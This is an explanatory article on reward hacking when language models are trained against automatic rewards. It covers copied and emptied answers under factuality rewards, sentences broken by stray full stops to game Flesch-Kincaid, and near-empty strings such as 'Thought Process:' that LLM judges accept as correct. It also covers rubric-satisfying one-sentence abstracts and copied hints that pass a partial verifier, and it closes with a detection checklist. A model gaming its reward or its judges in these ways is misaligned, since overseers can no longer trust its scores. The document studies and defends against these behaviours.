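The table shows what Qwen3.5-9B learned. Copied words are words in verbatim runs of at least five. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Exact match checks for known correct answers.

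| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

When trained on the reward alone, the model copied a few words and stopped. With the KL penalty, it copied about as much as it had originally, but its answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, it declined most questions. In every case, the reward rose and the answers contained fewer of the correct facts.

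GRPO contributes to this because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated that, among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported ones that the model had written itself, so it barely distinguishes between them. When they scored each sentence separately and gave no credit for copied or empty ones, copying fell and the models wrote more supported sentences of their own.

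Copying isn't always a fault, and an extract may be fine for a reader who wants a news story's main points. Raters in the OpenAI study gave the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summaries 5.54. Length explained part of the gap, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for it. In the question-answering experiment, the evidence that readers lost something comes from the exact-match scores.

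A factuality reward can also go wrong when the model has no passages to copy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to answer open questions at length, using a program that splits each answer into claims and checks them against web searches. With only the share of correct claims as the reward, the model learned to write short answers with little detail. Their final reward for an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them correct, is

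$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{a judge prefers it to the base model's answer}].$$

Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all correct, and another makes 50, of which 45 are correct. The first term is higher for the short answer (0.91 against 0.88), although that answer contains 35 fewer correct claims. With the second term added, the long answer scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.02.

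Rewarding detail allowed a different exploit. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to discourage such answers. With all three terms, the rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six test sets, and answers contained 23% more correct facts. Training used a faster version of the claim checker and the final tests used the original, so the two versions share most of their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also report that a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's more than half the time.

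Trained models produced both shortcuts, as well as the two-token summaries that Pang and colleagues got when training with a faithfulness classifier. The evidence that factual-consistency rewards encourage models to say less is therefore stronger than the evidence about appended phrases.

### Readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the school grade a reader needs to understand a text. For $W$ words, $S$ sentences and $Y$ syllables it is

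$$\mathrm{FKGL}=0.39\,\frac{W}{S}+11.8\,\frac{Y}{W}-15.59.$$

The sentence "The doctor told the patient that the new drug could cause serious side effects if he took it with alcohol." has 20 words and 27 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is $7.80+15.93-15.59=8.14$. Adding a full stop after "serious" gives "The doctor told the patient that the new drug could cause serious. Side effects if he took it with alcohol." The words and syllables are the same, but there are now two sentences, so the grade falls to $3.90+15.93-15.59=4.24$. By this measure the text is almost four grades easier, though it is harder to follow.

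Splitting a long sentence at a sensible point can help readers, but the Flesch-Kincaid score improves by the same amount wherever the full stop goes. This mattered less in the formula's original use. In 1975, researchers fitted it to the reading scores of 531 US Navy personnel on passages from training manuals (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021, *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*). People had written these passages, which presumably contained few errors.

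Tanprasert and Kauchak applied six simple edits to the outputs of five simplification systems. They also tracked BLEU and SARI, a score that compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in a human simplification. These are the results for a system called Dress-Ls when they edited every sentence:

| Edit | Grade | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Full stop at a random place | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
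| Longest word replaced with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

In the last row, the text falls below first-grade level, but SARI barely changes. Replacing the longest word with "the" even improves one part of SARI, because "the" is likely to occur in the human version too. BLEU falls, but editing a small share of the sentences is enough to change a ranking. Dress-Ls already led on BLEU and SARI. With a random full stop in one sentence out of ten, its grade level fell to 4.54, so it ranked first on that measure too, and its BLEU dropped only to 0.233.

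These edits are also hand-built, and Tanprasert and Kauchak did not train a model on the formula. Still, a model is much more likely to sample a full stop than a phrase about entailment, since every model writes full stops constantly. Gu and colleagues use a similar formula but reward closeness to a target grade rather than the lowest possible grade. That limits how much a model can gain by fragmenting sentences, but misplaced full stops could still help a text reach its target.

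### What simplifiers are trained on now

SARI is now used as a reward, though *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) notes that it correlates poorly with human judgements of simplicity, as do BLEU and Flesch-Kincaid. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, found a flaw before they began training. Their 7-billion-parameter model often failed to stop after the simplified sentence and kept writing up to the length limit. These overlong outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text matched more words in the reference. The model behaved this way without reward training or a deliberate attack on the metric.

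They added two penalties. An exact copy of the input loses 0.5 from its reward, which is at most 1, unless the reference is also a copy. An output more than five words longer than the reference has its reward multiplied by $e^{-4\Delta/L}$, where $L$ is the reference length and $\Delta$ is the number of words beyond it. With a 20-word reference, a 25-word output keeps its full reward and a 26-word output keeps 30%.

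Nearly half of the outputs incurred the length penalty at the start of training, and 5% or fewer did by the end. Without the penalty, training could have reinforced the many overlong outputs. A model can avoid the penalty on copying much more easily, by changing a single word. SARI rose after training on English data, from 47.8 to 50.4 on a Catalan test set translated from the same collection and from 43.3 to 44.5 on harder, expert-written simplifications. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues show that overlong output became rare, but because SARI was also the reward, they cannot show how much easier the sentences became to read.

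*Right at My Level* (2026) avoids readability formulas. It rewards the share of content words at or below the reader's level in a graded vocabulary list, minus the same share for the original text. Adding stray full stops no longer raises the reward, but deleting hard words still does. If 6 of a text's 10 content words are within the level, removing the other 4 raises the share from 0.6 to 1 without explaining anything. The system therefore also rewards coherence and preserving meaning, which it measures with entailment. An entailment check can catch such deletions only if it tests whether the simplified text supports the original, as well as the reverse.

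## Language-model judges and rubrics

A sentiment classifier or a readability formula measures one fixed property. A large language model can grade whatever property a developer describes in its prompt, and such judges have taken over much of the work that classifiers used to do in rewards. Some judges receive a correct answer along with the question and the output, and reply yes or no. Others receive only the question and the output. For tasks with no single correct answer, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, in which each criterion has its own weight:

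$$R=\frac{\text{total weight of the criteria that the output meets}}{\text{total weight of all the criteria}}.$$

Language-model judges replaced rule-based checkers partly because rules are bad at recognising correct answers in an unexpected form. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports that a rule-based checker graded 67.0% of answers correctly on one benchmark, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4o.

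A language-model judge is also less likely than a fastText classifier to be misled by a stray word. In the classifier, "great" adds the same amount wherever it appears. A language model computes its verdict from the whole sentence in order, and it can be prompted to check exactly what matters, such as whether the diner is still complaining. A rubric can also require the sentence to be grammatical. A recent model would very probably reject "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one" on both counts. But judges have other weaknesses, and a generator can exploit some of them with less than a word.

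### Near-empty answers that pass

Zhao and colleagues found during a failed training run that a language-model judge can accept a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. They were training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, and the judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the correct one. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, 94.3% of its answers were "Thought Process:" and another 3.0% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct.

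They then tried ten near-empty answers on twelve judges, including two they had retrained. The answers were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. Every judge also received the correct answer, and the general-purpose ones had instructions to reply no to anything unclear or incomplete.

The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers across five sets of questions. The "highest" column gives the highest rate any single answer reached on any one set. The last column gives the judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

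| Judge | Average accepted | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with near-empty examples added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

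GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to more than half of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7% of a harder set. A judge's agreement with people did little to predict this failure, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did but accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often.

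Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution, so that the submitted answer hardly matters. Removing the question from the prompt, which prevents this, cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on the grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised the rate to 95.5%.

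To fix this, they took 20,000 worked solutions by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The last row of the table shows the result. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B seems to come from the ordinary grading examples, because a judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1%. Adding the fragments eliminated most of the remaining false acceptances. But the fragments closely resemble several of the test answers, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence about how the judge would handle other kinds of bad answer.

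### Which flaws a generator finds

A generator can exploit a judge's flaw only if it sometimes writes the answer that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates. Suppose a share $\hat p$ of the generator's answers follow some bad pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability $a$. With 256 answers per training step, the pattern earns about

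$$256\cdot\hat p\cdot a$$

rewards per step, a quantity they call its exposure.

Their generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever wrote near-empty or similarly degenerate answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of 14 such patterns, and three training runs that started from the unmodified model produced no exploit in 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the generator to write the patterns at various low rates, then trained it against seven judges in 33 runs. An exploit took hold in 12 of them. The first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six.

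All 12 exploits occurred on hard problems, which the generator had initially solved about 17% of the time. GRPO's normalisation explains why. When the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts seven. On a hard problem, the near-empty answer is often the only one the judge accepts, so it gets the larger advantage.

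Rewriting models may need no such preparation, because many of them start out copying their input. If 20% of a model's early outputs were complaints with a positive word in front, a judge that accepted just 5% of them would give this edit an exposure of 2.6. In the 33 runs, no pattern below 1.92 took hold. (That threshold comes from mathematics problems and may not carry over.)

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for rubrics in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plant known biases in a judge and analyse separately how easily a generator discovers each bias and how far it can exploit it.

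### Whether stronger judges are harder to game

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that they are. Wang trained small generators on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from judges that received the problem and the generator's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 steps. The middle columns cover 200 test problems, and the last column gives the share of wrong training answers that the judge accepted late in training.

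| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 76% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to fool, but the last three rows show how much judges of about the same size can differ. None of the five judges improved the generator. The judges' errors don't fully explain this, because rewarding the same generator for truly correct answers produced no detectable gain either. A larger generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points from a reward for correct answers, and no judge produced as large a gain.

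The exploits in these runs were fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, the generator correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

A judge's own quality may affect how soon it is hacked more than the gap between its ability and the generator's, which some researchers expect to matter. In one case, Wang found that training fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the gap was bigger between the 3-billion-parameter judge and its small generator than between the 7-billion-parameter judge and its larger one. Wang tested only 12 pairings of judge and generator, which is too few to be sure.

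Other results suggest that stronger judges are not always harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a small judge with a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But on hard problems, the models being trained learned to exploit it in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" as the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 judges with 7 or 14 billion parameters accepted fewer near-empty answers than those with 32 or 72 billion.

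Both findings can be right. Wang measured each judge's quality on the generator's own early solutions, and the later exploits were more convincing solutions of the same kind. A lone bracket almost never occurs among ordinary answers, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't measure how it will treat a bracket. The crudest exploits may also be disappearing. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge from 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues tried.

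Fluent answers with a single flaw are a harder test. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good answer to contain one fault, such as an unsupported authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat. The flawed versions kept the originals' structure and had on average 1.01 times as many words, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the results.

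Eight reward models, which give each answer a number instead of a written verdict, scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the fault was a deleted caveat, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher only 21.4% of the time. Deleting a caveat is about as small an edit as adding "great", and it makes the answer sound more confident, a quality that reward models tend to overrate.

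Larger models generally did better here too, but not always. In the InternLM2 family, the average score rose from 70.0% with 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9% with 20 billion, but the score on one kind of false authority fell from 95.5% to 79.1%. Two models from another family, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, had higher averages than the largest InternLM2.

HARVE repairs such reward models, which compute a score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the answer and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues took pairs of answers that had fooled a model and measured how $h$ differed between the flawed answer and the good one. They then subtracted from $w$ the part that responds to those differences. For the kinds of fault they targeted, this raised the share of correct choices by 21.1 percentage points on average, without retraining.

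### When the output meets every criterion

A judge can also mark each criterion correctly and still reward a bad text. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write artificial abstracts of biology papers, so that researchers could share realistic text without exposing private data. Each request specified eight attributes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extracted the same eight attributes from the output, and the reward was the share that matched the request.

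One request was for a neuroscience abstract about fruit flies. It also specified laboratory experiments, behavioural data, a cellular scale, no particular disease, a sample of cells or animals, and the aim of investigating a mechanism. After reward training, the model answered with a 16-word sentence about "larval synaptic plasticity" and "spatial memory formation" in *Drosophila*. This sentence scored 8 out of 8, although real abstracts in this collection average around 300 tokens.

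The sentence earned its points with very little content. The word "experimentally" satisfied the criterion for laboratory work. Naming the fly satisfied both the organism and sample criteria, the latter on the grounds that animal studies rely on replicates. The sentence met the disease criterion because it mentioned no disease, so an empty output would have met it too. Across all outputs, the match with the requested attributes improved during training, while MAUVE, which measures how closely generated texts resemble real ones, fell sharply.

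The model wrote only one sentence, and most of the judge's marks for it are defensible, whereas the classifier in the sentiment case was wrong about a small edit that kept almost all of the input. In both cases, the exploit is a dominant strategy. Here, no full abstract can beat the single sentence on any of the eight criteria, so reweighting them wouldn't help. A more capable judge would probably give much the same marks.

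Adding a criterion for being a full abstract would help, but only with enough weight. Before reward training, the model's abstracts matched about 53% of the fields, or 4.3 out of 8. If the new criterion has weight $v$ and the others have weight 1, a typical full abstract beats the single sentence only if

$$\frac{4.3+v}{8+v}>\frac{8}{8+v},$$

so $v$ must exceed 3.7. With equal weights, the sentence would still win by 0.89 to 0.59. Hu and colleagues instead mixed imitation of the model's own best abstracts into the training, which kept most of the gain in matching and prevented the collapse.

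*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same problem with much stronger judges. After training a model on a medical rubric, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The judgments of overall quality also come from language models, so they don't establish what doctors or patients would prefer. But weak judges can't explain the disagreement, since the same kind of judge gave both verdicts.

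### Training on a partial check

An incomplete rubric gives equal reward to some good and some bad outputs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied which kind training favours, using a deliberately poor verifier (an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer).

The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were correct but which had at least one error in the first ten, so copying the hint passed the check without solving the task. The researchers first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the verifier rejects. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, on a total of 320 answers.

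| On test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

All five repetitions went the same way. Since correct answers and copied hints earned the same reward, it may seem odd that one displaced the other so completely. A small model of training from the same paper shows how this can happen. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer, $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error, and $p=p_G+p_H$ the total probability of acceptance. If the policy has one adjustable number for each kind of answer, training on acceptance changes the ratio of errors to correct answers at the rate

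$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(1-p)\,(p_H-p_G).$$

Whichever kind of accepted answer is more common at the start gets reinforced more often, so its lead grows. In the experiment, accepted errors started ahead, 39.1% to 30.5%. In real networks, the outcome also depends on how an update for one kind of answer affects the others. In simulations with shared parameters, correctness eventually fell even when errors made up only 30% of accepted answers at the start, but it rose throughout when they made up 10%. A style-transfer model trained with a pass-or-fail judge would be in the same position if most of its early accepted rewrites were complaints with "great" added in front.

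The size of the collapse doesn't predict what would happen in other systems. The verifier wasn't a language model and checked only two of the twelve digits, every prompt contained the shortcut, and fine-tuning had taught the model to use it.

A proof in the same paper applies more widely. Suppose a check accepts the same answers in two cases, but some of those answers are wrong in the first case and all of them are right in the second. Training receives identical rewards in both cases, so it produces identical outputs, updates and reward curves. No program given only this record can tell the two cases apart. The proof doesn't rule out a monitor that has more information about the task, and the extra information can be modest. Moya and colleagues revealed the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 labels per run, and used these labels to push the model away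 from accepted errors. With this training, 95.2% of its test answers were correct.

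## Judging outputs and measuring the gap with human ratings

Counting changed words can't identify a bad edit, because sometimes the task requires changing only one word. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) built the style-transfer systems in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* on the observation that a few words often carry a sentence's sentiment. In "The chicken was delicious", only "delicious" expresses sentiment, so replacing it with "bland" is enough to make the sentence negative.

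They also checked whether people edit this way. A program marked the words of each test sentence as sentiment or content, and they compared the marks with human rewrites. On Yelp, people changed 72% of the sentiment words and kept 61% of the content words. On Amazon, the figures were 54% and 71%. In a sample of Yelp cases that broke the pattern, 70% of the changed content words were unimportant (such as "whole" in "whole experience") and another 18% were paraphrases. People therefore concentrate on the sentiment words but reword more than they need to.

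### The criterion for a cheap edit

Two lines of research make small edits on purpose. In the first, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts altered test examples slightly so that the correct label changed. In a negative film review, for instance, "the premise is promising, gags are copious" became "the premise is perfect, gags are hilarious", and with a few more changes the review was positive. A classifier passes only if it labels every version correctly. Across ten datasets, models did worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. One person can produce 1,000 examples in about a week, which is little effort for testing a classifier that will serve as a reward. Passing doesn't prove the classifier is sound, since the experts can't cover every small edit.

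*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) automated the search for small edits, but its edits are meant to change the classifier's answer rather than the correct one. MiCE hides the words that most affect the classifier and has a language model fill the gaps with text suited to the opposite label. A binary search keeps the number of hidden words low. On film reviews, MiCE changed the classifier's answer every time while altering about 17% of the words.

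MiCE edits a text to change a classifier's answer while keeping most of the text and staying fluent, which is almost the objective of a sentiment-transfer reward. Because MiCE is meant to explain classifiers, an edit that works for a superficial reason is useful, and Ross and colleagues used such edits to find misleading patterns in datasets. A style-transfer model would give the same edit to a user as a finished rewrite. Running MiCE on a style classifier before using it to train a model could therefore show which edits the classifier would reward.

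Let $c(x)$ be the classifier's label for a text $x$ and $h(x)$ the label a careful reader would give. An adversarial example is an edit from $x$ to $y$ that changes $c$ but leaves $h$ the same. A true minimal edit changes $h$ and little else. Gardner and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

A shortcut edit satisfies all the component scores without doing the intended task. In sentiment transfer, most shortcut edits are adversarial examples that a generator found during training. Nonsense that the classifier mislabels isn't a shortcut edit if its fluency score is too low. But an edit can change the sentiment and still be a shortcut if it discards content and the content score barely falls.

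A reader who has the input but not the scores can judge most outputs by answering three questions. Does the output as a whole now have the target property? Has everything unrelated to that property been preserved? Could a person have written it? If the scores are high but any answer is no, the edit exploits the metrics. The answers are judgements that readers can dispute. In the table, the first two edits come from systems that Li and colleagues built, and the other three come from models that Liu and colleagues trained.

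| Input | Edit | Property | Content | Natural | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this is the worst game i have come across in a long time | "best" replaces "worst" | yes | yes | yes | true minimal edit |
| we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service | "great and quick" replaces "really slow and lazy" | yes | yes | yes | true minimal edit |
| wendy's has been know to be cheap with their drink refills for years | "great" added in front | no | yes | no | cheap edit |
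| this one does the job i need it for (praise, to be made negative) | "game" replaces "one" | no | no | yes | cheap edit |
| this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress | "best" replaces "first" | yes | partly | yes | hard to say |

The "worst game" and "this game" edits have the same self-BLEU, 78.3, when punctuation is counted. No limit on overlap could separate them, even though the first does the task perfectly and the second leaves the praise intact. A fluency score wouldn't help either, since both sentences are grammatical.

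The wedding dress sentence is hard to turn into praise because it contains no complaint. Replacing "first" with "best" makes it positive but loses the fact that this was the first shop. Keeping "first" and adding a compliment would invent an opinion the customer never gave. There may be no right answer, so it makes sense to have someone remove such inputs from the test set before anyone rates the outputs.

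### Two kinds of gap

Metric scores and human ratings can diverge during training, when the scores rise but the ratings stay flat or fall. They can also diverge on finished systems, when they rank the systems differently. Tag&Gen, for example, had the highest classifier accuracy but came last in human ratings on Amazon.

Li and colleagues compared seven systems' classifier scores with human ratings of how well the outputs matched the target sentiment on several datasets. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.991 on Yelp but −0.036 on Amazon, where the classifier's ranking did not predict the human one. The system that people rated highest for sentiment came fifth out of seven on the classifier. After reading the outputs, they traced this to the product imbalance that later produced the "game" and "phone" swaps.

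A disagreement about rankings shows that a score is unreliable, but not that any model has exploited it. Showing exploitation requires comparing the same system before and after reward training. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) includes an early comparison of this kind, for an English-to-French system trained first on human translations and then on a reward for sentence-level BLEU. Raters fluent in both languages compared four translations of each of 500 sentences, scoring them from 0 to 6.

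| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating didn't rise. Google's researchers offered three possible reasons: 500 sentences may have been too few, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people mean by quality.

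A rough calculation makes the first two less convincing. From the phrase-based system to the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by about 0.14. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence has a standard deviation of 1 (a guess, as the paper gives no figure), the standard error over 500 sentences is about 0.045, so a gain of 0.14 would probably have been detectable. The BLEU points gained through reward training therefore seem to have improved ratings less than those gained through a better design, although a straight line through two systems is crude evidence.

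The reward training produced no improvement that raters could see. The fall of 0.02 is noise, and nothing in the paper suggests that it made the model's outputs worse. Google left the reward training out of the experiments on its production data because the benefit was in doubt.

### A checking routine

The steps below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

**1. Scoring an unchanged copy and the human references.** On Yelp and Amazon, these controls showed that the usual scores misranked both copies and human references. The joint score of Krishna and colleagues does better on formality, giving copies 4.2 and the references 83.8. However, the references get full marks for similarity because the program compares them with themselves. Where each input has several human rewrites, it is fairer to score each one against the others.

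A program that adds a style word to every input makes a good third control. Pauli and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Cao and colleagues, note that this trick can game style-transfer evaluation. If the program scores as well as the trained model, evaluators can't use the scores to distinguish the two.

It also helps to know how much scores vary by chance. When Tikhonov and colleagues retrained the same models from scratch five times, accuracy varied by up to 5 points. The one-point difference in accuracy between the exploiting and repaired Yelp models could therefore be due to chance, but the exploiting model's 37-point fall when its outputs lost their first words is far larger than this variation.

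**2. Deleting or masking the changed words and rescoring.** First-word removal checks only one position, but a program that aligns the output with the input can find added and replaced words anywhere. But legitimate edits also depend on their new words. For example, without "best", nothing in "this is the game i have come across" is positive.

Comparing the masked text's score with the input's original score is therefore more informative. The earlier fastText example, with its invented word values, gave the complaint about the frozen patty a 0.10 probability of being positive. If "great" replaces "just" and is then masked, the probability is 0.15. If it replaces "frozen" instead, the probability is 0.27. The first score is closer to the original because masking the superficial edit leaves nearly the whole complaint. The difference is too small to judge one sentence by, but it should show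 in an average over a test set, with human rewrites masked in the same way for comparison.

This check misses edits that work by deleting words. Li and colleagues found that people often keep a sentiment word and change the words around it. When "don't like" becomes "like", for example, the output has no new word to mask.

**3. Compare word frequencies with real text.** Li and colleagues find sentiment words with a smoothed ratio of counts, and the same ratio can compare a model's outputs with human rewrites of the same inputs:

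$$\text{ratio}(w)=\frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the outputs}+1}{\text{count of } w \text{ in the human rewrites}+1}.$$

For "game" in the positive Amazon reviews rewritten as negative, the exploiting model's ratio is 146 (291 uses against one), and the repaired model's is 13.5, which is still high. Human rewrites are a better baseline than the inputs, because any good rewrite of a complaint will contain more praise than the complaint did. If there are no human rewrites, real text in the target style can be used instead. The negative training reviews contain "game" about 14 times per 500 sentences, so 291 uses would have stood out against that baseline too. Counting first words separately would catch a stock opening.

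**4. Rescoring with a different kind of metric.** A useful second metric has different training data and, ideally, works differently. Changing only the network isn't enough, since on Amazon, BERT learned from the same reviews as fastText and also favored the noun swaps.

**5. Reading the highest-scoring outputs.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs exploit the reward and it ranks them at the top. Someone who reads 30 outputs at random has about a 21% chance of seeing none of them, while the 30 highest-scoring outputs would all be exploits. A random sample is still needed to estimate how common they are. In both cases, the reader also needs to see the input, because a fluent sentence that omits half of the input's content looks fine by itself.

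**6. Blind human ratings.** Raters should see outputs from before and after training, mixed with copies and human rewrites, in random order and without labels. The earlier steps can reveal a problem, but only ratings can show how much better or worse the text has become.

### Why a second metric may share the fault

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied metric interference, their term for using the same metric, or related ones, both to build a translation system and to evaluate it. In their main experiment, they used a metric to choose one of 20 candidate translations of each sentence. These are the results for English to Chinese (lower is better for MetricX).

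| Selected by | COMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

Selecting by COMET improved scores on COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX, but BLEU fell by more than 4 points. A team that selected with COMET and tested only with MetricX would have reported a confirmed improvement. Such metrics don't always improve together, as COMET and BLEURT each fell slightly when the other was used for selection, though they agreed in the other three language directions tested.

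When two metrics share a bias, a gain on the second can seem to confirm a gain on the first even though part of it is bias. Suppose each metric's score is the sum of three independent parts: true quality, a bias that both metrics share, and an error of its own, accounting for 50%, 25% and 25% of the variance. The two metrics then have a correlation of 0.75, which is also the figure Pombal and colleagues report for COMET and BLEURT on single sentences. If the parts are normally distributed, selecting for the first metric until it rises by 1 point raises quality by 0.5, the shared bias by 0.25 and the metric's own error by 0.25. The second metric rises by 0.75, and a third of that is bias. Switching to the second metric removes only the first metric's own error. The correlation would also be 0.75 if quality accounted for 75% of the variance and the metrics shared no bias, so the correlation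 alone can't show whether the second metric is a good check on the first.

Translation metrics probably share biases, because most are similar networks trained on similar data. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET to select its outputs ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters.

An overlap score can be a poor check on a neural metric. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric matched people's judgments when comparing a system that used COMET to choose its outputs with that system's competitors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, COMET scored 0.828, even though it had been used to choose the outputs. CometKiwi and MetricX scored 0.822. The metric least likely to share COMET's bias was chrF, which counts shared character sequences, but it scored by far the lowest, at 0.596. When metrics of different kinds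 disagree, there is good reason to read the outputs, but the overlap score shouldn't decide which system is better.

Their remedy is to learn to predict COMET scores from the other metrics, using systems that didn't use COMET, and to replace the inflated scores with those predictions. With the standard set of metrics, this scored 0.828, no better than COMET itself. The best variant they tried used only metrics that rely on references and reached 0.866.

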